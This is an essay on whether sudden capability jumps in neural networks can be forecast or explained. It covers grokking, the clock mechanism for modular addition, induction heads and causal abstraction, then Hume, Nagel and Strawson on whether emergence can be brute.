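A loss curve can reduce surprises about when an ability will appear, provided that the loss falls regularly enough to extrapolate and post-training doesn't change too much. Even then, it might not predict the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, the ability that the AI Futures Project is waiting for. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that current base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce one, in which case it would arrive with no fall in loss. The curve doesn't reduce surprises about what kind of ability will appear, because someone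 still has to name the task.

Neither kind of surprise is strong evidence that causal understanding has limits. The public missed the bend of 2026 at least partly because OpenAI kept its training losses private until November, and METR's readers still cannot see most of the evidence about Anthropic. Such secrecy would produce the same surprises even if anyone with the data could understand every effect.

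## Explaining an ability after it has appeared

Researchers can sometimes explain an ability that nobody predicted, because once it exists they can search inside the network for what produces it. The best-understood example is a small network that memorised addition problems, seemed to stop learning, and then suddenly became able to solve new ones.

### What counts as an explanation

In practice, people who study the insides of neural networks use a standard close to the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. An explanation shows how Y would have differed if X had been different. A falling barometer lets us predict a storm, but pushing the needle back up doesn't prevent the storm, so the reading doesn't explain it. The air pressure helps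 explain the storm, because different pressure would have meant different weather.

The mechanist account asks for more detail. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, follow Machamer and colleagues in defining a mechanism as an organised system of parts whose activities and interactions produce a phenomenon. To explain how a heart pumps blood, for instance, we name its chambers and valves, describe how they contract and close, and show why this arrangement drives blood in one direction. In a neural network, the mechanism is usually a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out a particular computation. The search for circuits goes by the name of mechanistic interpretability, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares its aims to those of neuroscience. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations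 in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that its explanations must be falsifiable, so an experiment has to be able to prove them wrong. (Some philosophers demand more than either account does, namely insight into why the effect has to follow.)

Interventions are also the main evidence for mechanisms. A researcher may be able to tell from a model's internal activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, but as Millière and Buckner point out, this doesn't show that the model uses the information. When researchers erased the information in experiments, models got worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is stronger evidence that they use it.

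Disabling a part in this way is called ablation. Patching instead inserts internal states from elsewhere, as in the June 2026 experiment that moved attention patterns between copies of a model. Both methods need controls, because almost any damage might lower a score. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) therefore compares disabling the 2% of attention heads in each layer that look most relevant with disabling the same number chosen at random.

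An ablation that does little harm is harder to interpret, because a model can keep an ability after losing a head it was using. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes a study of how models work out the meaning of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Disabling the heads that linked "lamb" to the word before it hurt performance more than disabling random heads did, but it never removed the ability completely, especially in larger models, where several heads did similar work.

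### Learning long after memorising

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of mathematical operations. One table was for division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, like hours on a clock. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network had no information about which numbers were larger or close together.

The network trained on half of the table. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 training steps, but showed very little ability on the other half until about 100,000 steps. It came close to mastering the other half only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking". Someone who saw only the scores from the first 50,000 steps could reasonably have concluded that the network had memorised its examples and would never do more.

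The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. On another operation, when the network trained on between 25% and 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. Removing five points would therefore make that time roughly five to eight times as long.

### How the network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where 70 + 60 = 17 because 130 − 113 = 17. The training examples covered 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network grokked after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through those examples.

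The network treats addition as rotation. To add a and b, it does the following:

1. It turns each number into an angle, w × a and w × b, and represents the angles by their sines and cosines. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines the two angles using the identity cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for sines. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the wrapping round takes care of itself.
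3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the scores.

With only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6.

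Across all input pairs, the network produces about 1.4 million output scores, and a formula with five cosines accounts for 95% of their variation. Ablation experiments, which remove parts of the computation, give more convincing evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten internal directions that carry the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

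Even this account isn't quite complete, since about 15% of the units in the middle layer don't closely follow a formula with a single frequency. A formula can also fit a network's outputs well without describing the algorithm it uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares this algorithm, nicknamed the clock, with an alternative called the pizza, which multiplies each clock score by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b. The clock formula accounts for 81% of the variation in the outputs of a pure pizza algorithm. A better test is whether the score of the correct answer depends on that difference. In the networks of that study it hardly did, which suggests that they use the clock. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), however, earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could produce a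 different mechanism for the same task.

### What happened before the jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier copies of the network. They were after progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before an ability appears and are causally linked to it, and they defined two:

- Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the outputs except the five key frequencies. It shows how well the network would do with the clock algorithm alone.
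- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing those five frequencies. It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

Training also included weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a parameter stays large only if its size helps lower the loss. The measures showed three phases of training.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on training examples | Loss on new examples | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
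|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | stays low | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network spent about 8,000 epochs building the circuit before its scores on new problems began to improve. The scores jumped during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had presumably been outweighing the circuit's output on those problems.

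Changes to the training support this account. Without weight decay or some other method of discouraging complicated solutions, the network never grokked. With enough training data, the losses on training and unseen examples fell together, so there was no delay. Both losses still fell sharply, so memorisation explains the delay but not all of the abruptness. Havlík would call the ability emergent even though researchers now know how the network adds.

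### Whether the mechanism would have allowed the forecast

The progress measures would not have helped anyone predict the first jump. To calculate the restricted loss at epoch 5,000, a researcher needs to know the five frequencies that the finished network will use. Frequencies from an earlier run don't help, because they differ between runs. One run on addition modulo 109 finished with 6, 7, 22 and 25, and another with 29, 37, 38 and 49. Nanda and colleagues also measured how concentrated the parameters were on any few frequencies, but this rose sharply only during cleanup. They concede that they had no general way to predict when the transition would happen.

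*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) fills part of the gap by explaining how a similar network comes to use some frequencies and not others. Frequencies compete within each unit, and the winner depends on how strong each one is in the random starting values and how well its waves line up. Researchers can therefore identify the cause of a choice that had looked arbitrary.

The timing has also become more predictable. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports that in some very simple models, researchers can derive when grokking will happen from the number of examples, the strength of measures such as weight decay, and the geometry of the problem. For more complicated networks, they look for warning signs during training:

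- *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses a measure of entropy inside the network, which accounts for about 54% of the variation in the time remaining before grokking. The study attributes the rest to differences between seeds. On average, its forecasts first came within 20% of the right time about 12,000 steps ahead.
- *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses a geometric signal. In one set of 13 runs, 12 grokked, and in 11 of those the signal appeared first. The warning was long, covering at least half of the time to grokking at the fastest learning rate and 97% at the slowest.

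Such a signal is useful only if it rarely appears without a jump following. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) criticises some earlier indicators because nobody had measured their false-alarm rates, and reports that its own similar indicator failed when retested.

A researcher could use either the entropy signal or the geometric one to forecast a jump without knowing that the network adds by rotation. Nanda and colleagues understood the ability but could not forecast the jump. Grokking is therefore a real example of what the double pendulum illustrated, except that better theory and measurement are already improving the forecasts.

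### Induction heads in language models

The closest counterpart in language models is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. The first passes information about each token to the token after it. The second, the induction head, can then find a token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and raise that token's probability of coming next. This lets a model complete "atten-" with "tion" when the whole word appeared earlier in the prompt.

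Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the model also gained most of its in-context learning. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When they changed the network's design so that induction heads formed at a different time, the gain shifted in the same way. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

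The researchers suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of every size, but they rated their evidence for this as strong and causal only for small attention-only models. They rated the evidence for large models "medium" and correlational, so something else that changed at the same time could have produced the gain.

Later work justified this caution. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that in-context learning is driven by a different group called function-vector heads. These heads represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as translating into French, and few of them are also induction heads. The two findings may partly concern different things, since predicting text more accurately later in a passage isn't the same as learning a task from examples. Either way, the original circuit is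 real but explains less of in-context learning than its discoverers hoped.

The location of the circuit also varies. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports that three runs differing only in their seed produced 12 induction heads in all, with none in the same place in all three runs. When the three runs began from the same network, already trained on English text, three of its four induction heads were in the same place every time. An explanation therefore applies to many models if it describes the two-step circuit, but to only one if it names a particular head.

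In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Aoyama and Wilcox point out that researchers understood how induction heads work long before knowing when or why the heads form. They use the training setup, including batch size, text length and how often pairs of words occur together, to predict when the heads will form. As *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* notes, their formula gives one time for each setup, so it can't account for differences between random seeds.

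### Large circuits and rival explanations

The modular addition network is unusually easy to explain, since five frequencies summarise almost everything it does. In large language models, researchers trace circuits by following the influence of internal features from the prompt to the answer and drawing the result as a graph. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic's researchers as saying that, even in fairly simple contexts, a faithful description of the mechanisms apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Researchers might be able to use a graph of that size to predict the effect of every intervention and still understand little. A smaller graph would be easier to follow but would leave out part of the computation.

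Sometimes a description is complicated only because the researchers chose the wrong variables. Networks can also grok multiplication modulo a prime number, but when researchers looked for the frequencies that had worked for addition, all of them seemed to matter. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the complexity came from the method of analysis. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are written as exponents, the network's method uses few frequencies and is much the same as the clock. Power and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that the two problems are equivalent for a network that sees only arbitrary symbols. Nobody knows whether the huge graphs of language models would shrink in the same way if researchers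 found better variables.

A different difficulty arises when too many explanations fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

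The network was small enough to examine exhaustively. The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

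Widening each layer from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may not have this problem, but argue that someone would have to show why.

Some of these explanations may not be serious rivals, because the intact network might not rely on every circuit that can compute XOR by itself. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed tests that used interventions. An engineer who wants to predict the effects of changes could use any of them, but someone who wants to know which algorithm the network follows has no answer. An ability with this many explanations is nearly the opposite of a brute fact, which has none.

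The test behind those matches comes from a theory called causal abstraction. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that intervening on one has the same effect as the matching intervention on the other. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm matches any network perfectly if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper also reports nearly perfect matches for networks with random parameters, on tasks that included filling in the missing name in a sentence like the one about John and Mary. Testing on held-out examples wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the mappings worked on those too.

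If the mapping between an algorithm and a network can be complex enough, any algorithm can be made to match any network. The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, usually linear ones, in which a variable corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. But networks may not always represent things so simply. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), small networks trained to repeat sequences use non-linear representations, but no one has found a causal variable represented this way in a pre-trained large language model. Limiting the mappings is therefore reasonable for now. The explanation of modular addition uses ten linear directions and a fixed trigonometric formula, which leave little room for the mapping itself to produce the match, so it is largely safe from this problem.

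### Why training produced the ability

Even a perfect description of a finished network explains only how it does something, not why it came to do it that way. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most research on circuits explains how networks work but neglects why they came to work that way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* draws the same distinction. Disabling part of a finished model can show that the model needs the part, but not how the part arose.

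The two questions call for different interventions. Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the addition network to find out how it works. They trained other networks without weight decay or with more data to find out why it stopped relying on memorised answers. One would have to change the network's starting values to explain why it uses frequencies 14 and 35 instead of 13 and 36.

Ignoring a network's training history can lead to mistakes. Biderman and colleagues give the example of units in image classifiers that respond to only one kind of object. These units seemed promising for explaining how the networks work, but researchers found that they harmed performance, and later that they were left over from early training. Biderman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which studying training helped explain an ability. Researchers had noticed that language models suddenly develop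 an internal representation of syntax shortly before their grammar improves. By changing when the representation developed, they confirmed that it helped cause the improvement.

Biderman and colleagues propose three increasingly difficult tests of progress: predicting a property of a model before training finishes, redirecting training when it is going wrong, and designing training that reliably produces a chosen property. They stress that passing these tests doesn't guarantee understanding, because a researcher could find a good recipe by trying thousands. They answer the objection that training is too complex or too random for theory by noting that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes and have successful theories.

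Induction heads show how hard the second question can be. Training improves a network by small steps that each lower the loss, but the first head of the circuit may be useless without the second, and the second is useless without the first. Nanda and colleagues considered whether the first head might initially form because it is useful for something else. That can't be the full explanation, because the circuit also forms in networks trained on random tokens with a repeated passage, where knowing the previous token never helps by itself. Another possibility is that the network's random starting values already contain weak versions of many circuits, and training strengthens the useful ones. The competition between frequencies in the addition network works somewhat like this, but that doesn't show that induction heads form the same way.

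A good theory of how things develop can predict something that nobody has seen. Biderman and colleagues recall that in 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the bottom of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long, and inferred that a moth must exist with a tongue long enough to reach it. Biologists found the moth about four decades later. A comparable theory of training would let researchers infer from the training data and procedure that a model will acquire an ability, even one that nobody had thought to test. The current explanations of grokking and induction heads can't do this, since researchers began with abilities they had already observed.

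## Whether a cause must make its effect intelligible

Darwin could infer the moth from the orchid because he knew a great deal about flowers and insects. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that without such experience nobody could infer any effect from its cause, however closely they examined the cause. If Hume was right, an ability that surprises the people who trained a network is like every other effect in nature, because none of them can be inferred without experience. Other philosophers think that a cause must contain the reason for its effect, so an effect we cannot understand is a sign that we don't fully know its cause.

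### What reason can find in a cause

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, Hume divides everything we can reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. We can establish a relation of ideas, such as that three times five is half of thirty, by thought alone, and denying it leads to a contradiction. We may be just as sure of a matter of fact, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow, but we can deny it without contradiction.

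Hume argues that cause and effect belong with the matters of fact. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. A cause and its effect are distinct events. The motion of one billiard ball is one thing, and the motion of the ball it strikes is another.
2. We can therefore conceive of the cause without its usual effect. Both balls might stop dead, or the first might bounce straight back.
3. Whatever we can distinctly conceive involves no contradiction.
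4. Reason alone can rule out only contradictions, so it cannot tell us which of these events will follow.

Hume argues that even Adam, with perfect powers of reasoning, could not have told from the clearness and fluidity of water that it would suffocate him. He thinks the same is true of billiard balls, and that we overlook it only because we have seen so many collisions.

We learn from experience what to expect when one ball hits another, but not why the second ball must move. The hundredth collision looks just like the first, so if we could see why, we would have seen it the first time. We also can't prove from past experience that the future will resemble the past, because any such proof would already assume that it will. Anyone who extends a scaling law to a larger model relies on the same assumption.

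According to Hume, we can explain many particular effects by tracing them to a few general causes, such as gravity or the transfer of motion by impact, but we can't say why those causes operate as they do.

Hume puts the point more starkly in *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, part of an earlier book: "Any thing may produce any thing." This could be a claim about knowledge, that before experience we cannot rule out any cause for any effect, or a claim about the world, that nothing in a cause's nature makes it have one effect rather than another. Galen Strawson, a contemporary British philosopher, accepts the claim about knowledge. In *Realistic Monism* (2006), he calls the claim about the world a misreading of Hume and points out that Hume, elsewhere in his book, limits the remark to what we can tell a priori (independently of experience).

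According to *The Argument for Panpsychism from Experience of Causation* (Mørch, 2019), many scholars think Hume rejected irreducible causal powers, while some, including Strawson, think he only denied that we can form a positive idea of them. Hume's texts give some support to each reading. He writes that nature conceals the powers on which the effects of objects depend, which suggests that such powers exist. But he defends the remark about "any thing" partly by the principle that constant conjunction determines causation, which seems to leave no role for hidden powers. Whether or not Hume believed it, the Humean view is a claim about the world, that causation is nothing more than regular succession.

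Some critics replied that we observe a cause at work whenever we act. According to Mørch, William James held that our own activity gives us perfectly comprehensible instances of causation. Hume had already conceded that we feel an effort when we push against something, but he thought this feeling gives us no precise idea of power, partly because we also attribute power to lifeless objects, which feel nothing. Even if James was right about moving an arm, the experience wouldn't help anyone understand why a network with certain parameters gives a certain answer.

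### The demand for a sufficient reason

Rationalists about causation can reply that Adam knew too little about water, since he had only its outward qualities to go on. They think someone who fully understood the cause would see why the effect follows, much as someone who understands what a triangle is can see why its angles add up to two right angles.

The demand that a cause make its effect intelligible is closely tied to the principle of sufficient reason, the claim that every fact has an explanation. The demand is more specific because it requires the explanation of an effect to lie in the nature of its cause. If God simply decreed that fire should burn, the decree would explain why fire burns, but nobody could find that explanation by studying fire.

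*Brute Facts about Emergence* (Symons, 2018) highlights Peter van Inwagen's objection that if the principle of sufficient reason is true, nothing could have been otherwise. His argument is roughly that all the truths that could have been false can be joined into one combined truth, which, by the principle, must have an explanation. If that explanation could have been false, it is part of the combined truth and has to help explain itself. If it could not have been false, and if a sufficient reason guarantees whatever it explains, then the combined truth could not have been false either, which contradicts its being made up of truths that could have been false.

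One way to avoid this problem is to allow explanations that don't guarantee what they explain. But then a complete explanation of an effect might not show why the effect had to follow, as the rationalist wanted it to.

Symons prefers to treat the principle as a rule of inquiry rather than a claim about reality. If someone says that an airliner disappeared for no reason, we should be sceptical, because people who look for explanations have so often found them. That past success justifies looking again, but it doesn't guarantee that an explanation always exists. Researchers who face an unexplained capability jump can follow this rule without deciding whether the universe is fully intelligible.

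Sanford (1994), in *Causation and Intelligibility*, takes a position between Hume and the rationalists. Sanford holds that some inferences are both causal and a priori, and that they are causal because of the character of the things they relate, not because of a special kind of logical relation. Sanford doesn't claim that we can know any general causal principle a priori, or that there is an irreducible kind of causal necessity.

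For example, if a rigid gear with 20 teeth drives a rigid gear with 10 teeth without slipping, the second must turn twice when the first turns once. We can work out this effect from its cause by ordinary arithmetic.

Hume could reply that only experience tells us that the gears are rigid and won't pass through each other. This seems right, but it is compatible with Sanford's position. Experience gives us the description of the cause, and if that description is detailed enough, reason can derive the effect from it. Hume says something similar about mechanics, where geometry helps us apply laws of motion that we could discover only through experience.

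### Nagel's four premises

Brute emergence would be a case where a property appears whenever certain parts form a certain complicated arrangement, and nothing about the parts, known or unknown, explains why. On the Humean view, this would be one more basic regularity. A rationalist has to say that such a case is impossible, or that the property appears without a cause.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel relied on the rationalist verdict in *Panpsychism* (1979). Panpsychism is the view that the basic physical constituents of the universe have mental properties. Nagel derives it from four premises:

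1. **Material composition.** Living organisms consist entirely of matter, and any matter could become part of one.
2. **Nonreductionism.** Mental states such as thoughts and sensations are not physical properties of the organism, and its physical properties alone do not imply them.
3. **Realism.** Mental states are nevertheless properties of the organism, since there is no soul for them to belong to.
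4. **Nonemergence.** Complex systems have no truly emergent properties. Apart from a system's relations to other things, all its properties derive from those of its parts and the effects the parts have on each other when combined.

Nonreductionism and realism together imply that organisms have mental properties that don't follow from their physical properties. Nonemergence implies that these mental properties derive from properties of the organism's parts, so the parts must have some properties that are not physical. Since any matter could become part of an organism, all matter must have these nonphysical properties.

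Nagel acknowledges that nonemergence is the premise that requires a stronger view of causation than the Humean one. If causation were only regular correlation, a law that organisms in physical state P are always in mental state M would be enough for P to explain M. Nagel rejects this because he thinks true causes make their effects happen. Given what heat and water are, he says, it is literally impossible to heat water beyond a certain point at normal pressure without it boiling.

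The boiling example is less decisive than it looks. Boiling follows from the way water molecules move and attract each other, but Hume would ask how we could tell by reason alone, from examining one molecule, that it must attract another. Nagel answers that a particle's properties, such as an electron's charge, imply how it will interact. If having a charge just means being disposed to interact that way, the implication is trivial. If it means something more, a Humean can doubt that the interaction follows.

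Nagel lists panpsychism among several "hopelessly unacceptable" solutions to the mind–body problem and does not claim to have proved it. He also sets out the consequences of rejecting each premise. Rejecting material composition leads to dualism, which has its own problems about how body and soul affect each other. Rejecting nonreductionism means accepting some reduction of the mental, and he finds none plausible. Rejecting realism would require an alternative that nobody has yet developed.

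Anyone who rejects nonemergence has to accept irreducible laws connecting complex bodily states with mental ones. In Nagel's view, mental states would then in a sense have no causal explanation, because nothing would necessitate them. He doesn't believe the world is like that, but he allows that one could hold this position.

### Strawson on brute emergence

Strawson argues for a similar conclusion by attacking brute emergence directly. He begins with liquidity. No single water molecule is liquid, but many together form a liquid because they slide past each other instead of locking into a lattice. Once we understand this, nothing about the liquidity remains puzzling. Similarly, eleven things that are not cricket teams can make up a cricket team.

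Strawson claims that if Y emerges from X, it must do so in virtue of something about X alone, and that something must be sufficient for Y. When he says that emergence must be "intelligible", he means that there is a reason for it in the nature of things, which God could see even if we couldn't. He accepts that all human explanations end in facts that are simply given, and he is willing to grant that the most basic things have their basic properties for no reason.

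He argues that brute emergence would be a miracle every time it happened, because nothing about X would account for Y. If Y still appeared whenever X did, the miracle would follow a law, which is a contradiction because a miracle is by definition a violation of a law of nature.

An emergentist can deny that Y's appearance is a miracle, because if there is a law that Y accompanies X, Y's appearance conforms to that law. It looks miraculous only to someone who already believes that a law needs a basis in the nature of X, so Strawson relies here on a stronger view of causation than the Humean one.

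Strawson also argues that if emergence could be brute, nothing would be ruled out. Concrete objects could come from abstract ones, and dross could turn into gold. A Humean can agree, as Hume did, that reason alone doesn't rule these things out. But experience gives us excellent grounds for not expecting dross to turn into gold. Strawson also insists that brute cases shouldn't be called "emergence". Perhaps they shouldn't, but renaming them wouldn't show that the world contains no brute laws of this kind.

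Hume's argument concerns distinct events, so liquidity doesn't really test it. The liquid is the sliding molecules, not a separate event that follows their sliding. Even a strict Humean can therefore agree that anyone who knows enough about the molecules can work out that they form a liquid.

Bruentrup, in *Emergent Panpsychism*, traces panpsychists' resistance to emergence to what he calls the genetic argument, that nothing can give what it doesn't have. In his version, higher-level physical things can emerge from physical things, but it is unintelligible how minds could emerge from a purely physical world, or material objects from a world of abstractions. A neural network's ability to add, as tests measure it, easily meets this standard, because the network's parts multiply and add numbers and the network as a whole does more of the same kind of thing.

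### Two incompatible packages

Nagel and Strawson both need a strong view of causation, and there may be a general reason for this. In *Panpsychism, Emergentism and the Metaphysics of Causation* (*Pacific Philosophical Quarterly*, 2018), Lewtas argues that panpsychism requires a strong account of causation, partly because panpsychism is a rationalist view. Lewtas also argues that emergentism, the view that some properties are truly emergent, entails a weak account that is incompatible with any strong one. The paper suggests that each position belongs to a broad set of metaphysical views, and that the two sets are inconsistent with each other.

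The way panpsychists argue gives this some support. Leidenhag, in *Why a Panpsychist Should Adopt Theism*, finds that most of them reject emergence by appealing either to the principle of sufficient reason or to a principle about causes. The division between panpsychism and emergence may not be so neat, however, because Bruentrup defends a panpsychism in which the unified experience of a whole organism is itself emergent. If Lewtas is right, anyone who holds this view has to explain which account of causation it uses.

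If panpsychists and emergentists start from different accounts of causation, neither can refute the other just by appealing to their own account. Nagel and Strawson show what follows if causes must necessitate their effects. Someone who doubts that premise can accept their reasoning and still believe in brute emergence.

### What it costs to accept brute facts

Vintiadis (2018), in *There is Nothing (Really) Wrong with Emergent Brute Facts*, defends the view that emergent facts can be brute. The paper first separates three things people may mean by a brute fact: one whose explanation we haven't found yet, one whose explanation is beyond human minds, and one that has no explanation. Only the third kind is brute in the sense that matters to the dispute. A capability jump that nobody has explained could be any of the three.

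Vintiadis answers three objections to emergent brute facts:

- **They are incoherent.** If Y depends on X, it may seem that X must explain Y. But Y can depend on X, in the sense that it never occurs without X, even if X alone is not sufficient for Y. According to emergentists, Y follows from X together with a law connecting them. Once we include the law, Y is no longer brute, although the law is. Vintiadis argues that this is no worse than the law of gravity, which physicalists, who hold that everything is ultimately physical, accept without a deeper explanation.
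- **They make theories more complicated.** Physicalism has fewer brute facts, but simplicity is a reason to prefer one theory to another only if both explain the phenomena. According to Vintiadis, no current theory explains the properties that emergentists regard as their best examples.
- **Science keeps explaining them away.** Physical science has explained many things that once seemed irreducible. Vintiadis replies that these successes don't guarantee the next one, especially when nobody can say what the explanation would look like.

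The reply about laws shows that Strawson's opponents are not contradicting themselves. It wouldn't satisfy Strawson, who wants the reason for Y to lie in X alone.

The third reply is harder to assess. Vintiadis thinks that insisting an explanation must exist becomes inappropriate at some point, and that the evidence already supports accepting some brute facts, with consciousness as the main candidate. But Vintiadis also warns against mistaking the limits of our explanatory tools for limits of the world. It is hard to know when repeated failure to explain something justifies accepting it as brute, rather than just reflecting the limits of our tools.

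Capability jumps don't require such a fine judgement. Researchers know what an explanation of an ability looks like, because they have a detailed one for modular addition and a partial one for in-context learning. By Vintiadis's standard, it would be far too early to call other abilities brute.

Symons is also sympathetic to emergence, but describes what can go wrong when people declare a fact brute too soon. In the 1920s, a group of British philosophers took the differences between chemistry and physics as evidence that chemical properties were emergent. After Schrödinger published his equation for quantum mechanics in 1926, most scientists came to believe that physics could explain chemistry. Some philosophers still dispute this, arguing that the equation alone doesn't capture the difference between ethanol and dimethyl ether, which contain the same atoms in different arrangements. Even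 so, the British philosophers' evidence did not justify their confidence.

Symons gives one example of a fact that provably lacks a certain kind of explanation. Bell's theorem shows that no theory in which all influences are local, including any that nobody has thought of yet, can account for certain predictions of quantum mechanics. Symons describes such results as rare. Nobody has proved anything comparable about language models and three-digit addition.

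### A capability jump on each view

On the Humean view, we learn nothing special about the intelligibility of causes from a capability jump. We can't deduce a network's abilities from its training by reason alone, just as we can't deduce one billiard ball's motion from another's. We find collisions obvious and capability jumps astonishing because we have seen many more collisions. GPT-3 therefore gave Humeans no new evidence that all causal laws are equally opaque to reason.

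The Humean must still ask whether the jump follows from more general laws of nature, as the tides follow from gravity, or is an extra basic law. If it follows from more general laws, we can explain it as well as we can explain anything.

A rationalist also has to ask whether the jump follows from something else, and the answer matters more to them. If the jump follows from the network and its training, it is as intelligible as the liquidity of water. But if someone could know everything about the network and its training and still be unable to derive the ability, that would be a problem for the rationalist, because the causes would not contain a sufficient reason for their effect.

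### Whether arithmetic leaves room for a brute law

One reply is that the derivation always exists, because a neural network does nothing but arithmetic. We can write its output as

y = f(x; θ),

where x is the input, θ stands for all the parameters, and f is a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. Training is a calculation too. In its simplest form, each step replaces θ with

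θ − η × g,

where η is the learning rate and g is a list of numbers, calculated from the current parameters and some of the training data, that shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly.

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how this can explain a jump. It has two inputs, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1, and its task is to output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It calculates

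h = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = a + b − w × h,

and we count any output above 0.5 as a 1 and anything else as a 0. Only w changes during training, and it starts at 0. The network then answers three of the four possible cases correctly. It fails when both inputs are 1, because its output is 2.

Suppose each training step moves w a fifth of the way from its current value to 2, where the output for this case would be exactly 0. After n steps, the output is 2 × 0.8ⁿ. After six steps it is 0.52, which still counts as a 1. After seven it is 0.42, which counts as a 0, so the network's score jumps from 75% to 100%.

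The jump at the seventh step follows from the starting value and the training rule as a relation of ideas. Accepting both and denying the jump would be a contradiction, like denying that three times five is half of thirty. A large model involves far more arithmetic, and its training data and seed supply many more starting facts, but the same kind of reasoning applies.

If it were a brute law, with no further explanation, that networks with more than 100 billion parameters can add, the law could affect a network's answers only if they sometimes differed from the results of the network's calculation. Engineers would regard such a difference as a hardware or software fault, and could look for it by repeating the calculation on another machine. If the answers never differ, the law has no effect, because the calculation already determines every answer.

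The link between a network's correct answers and its ability to add needs no extra law, either. As tests measure it, the ability to add is giving correct answers to addition problems, so a network that gives them has the ability, just as eleven suitably organised players are a cricket team.

Emergentists can resist a similar argument about people. Vintiadis points out that nobody has a complete physical explanation of why a thirsty person gets up for a glass of water, so the evidence that physical causes are always sufficient is missing exactly where it is most needed. This reply isn't available for a network's answers, because the complete calculation is how the computer produces them. (Whether a network could also be conscious is a separate dispute.)

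The arithmetic does leave the laws of physics unexplained. It shows what a network will answer if the computer calculates correctly, but engineers know from experience and from those laws that a particular arrangement of silicon and electric charge does calculate correctly. Some of the laws may be brute. But the same laws govern a pocket calculator and a small model that can't add, so they can't explain why a larger model can.

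### Whether a derivation is enough for understanding

The complete derivation would be useless to a human. A model like GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations for each token, roughly two per parameter. At one operation per second without a break, a person would need about 11,000 years to work out a single token of the answer to 556 plus 497. Deriving the parameters from the training data as well would take about 3 × 10²³ operations, or some 10¹⁶ years at the same rate, which is hundreds of thousands of times the age of the universe.

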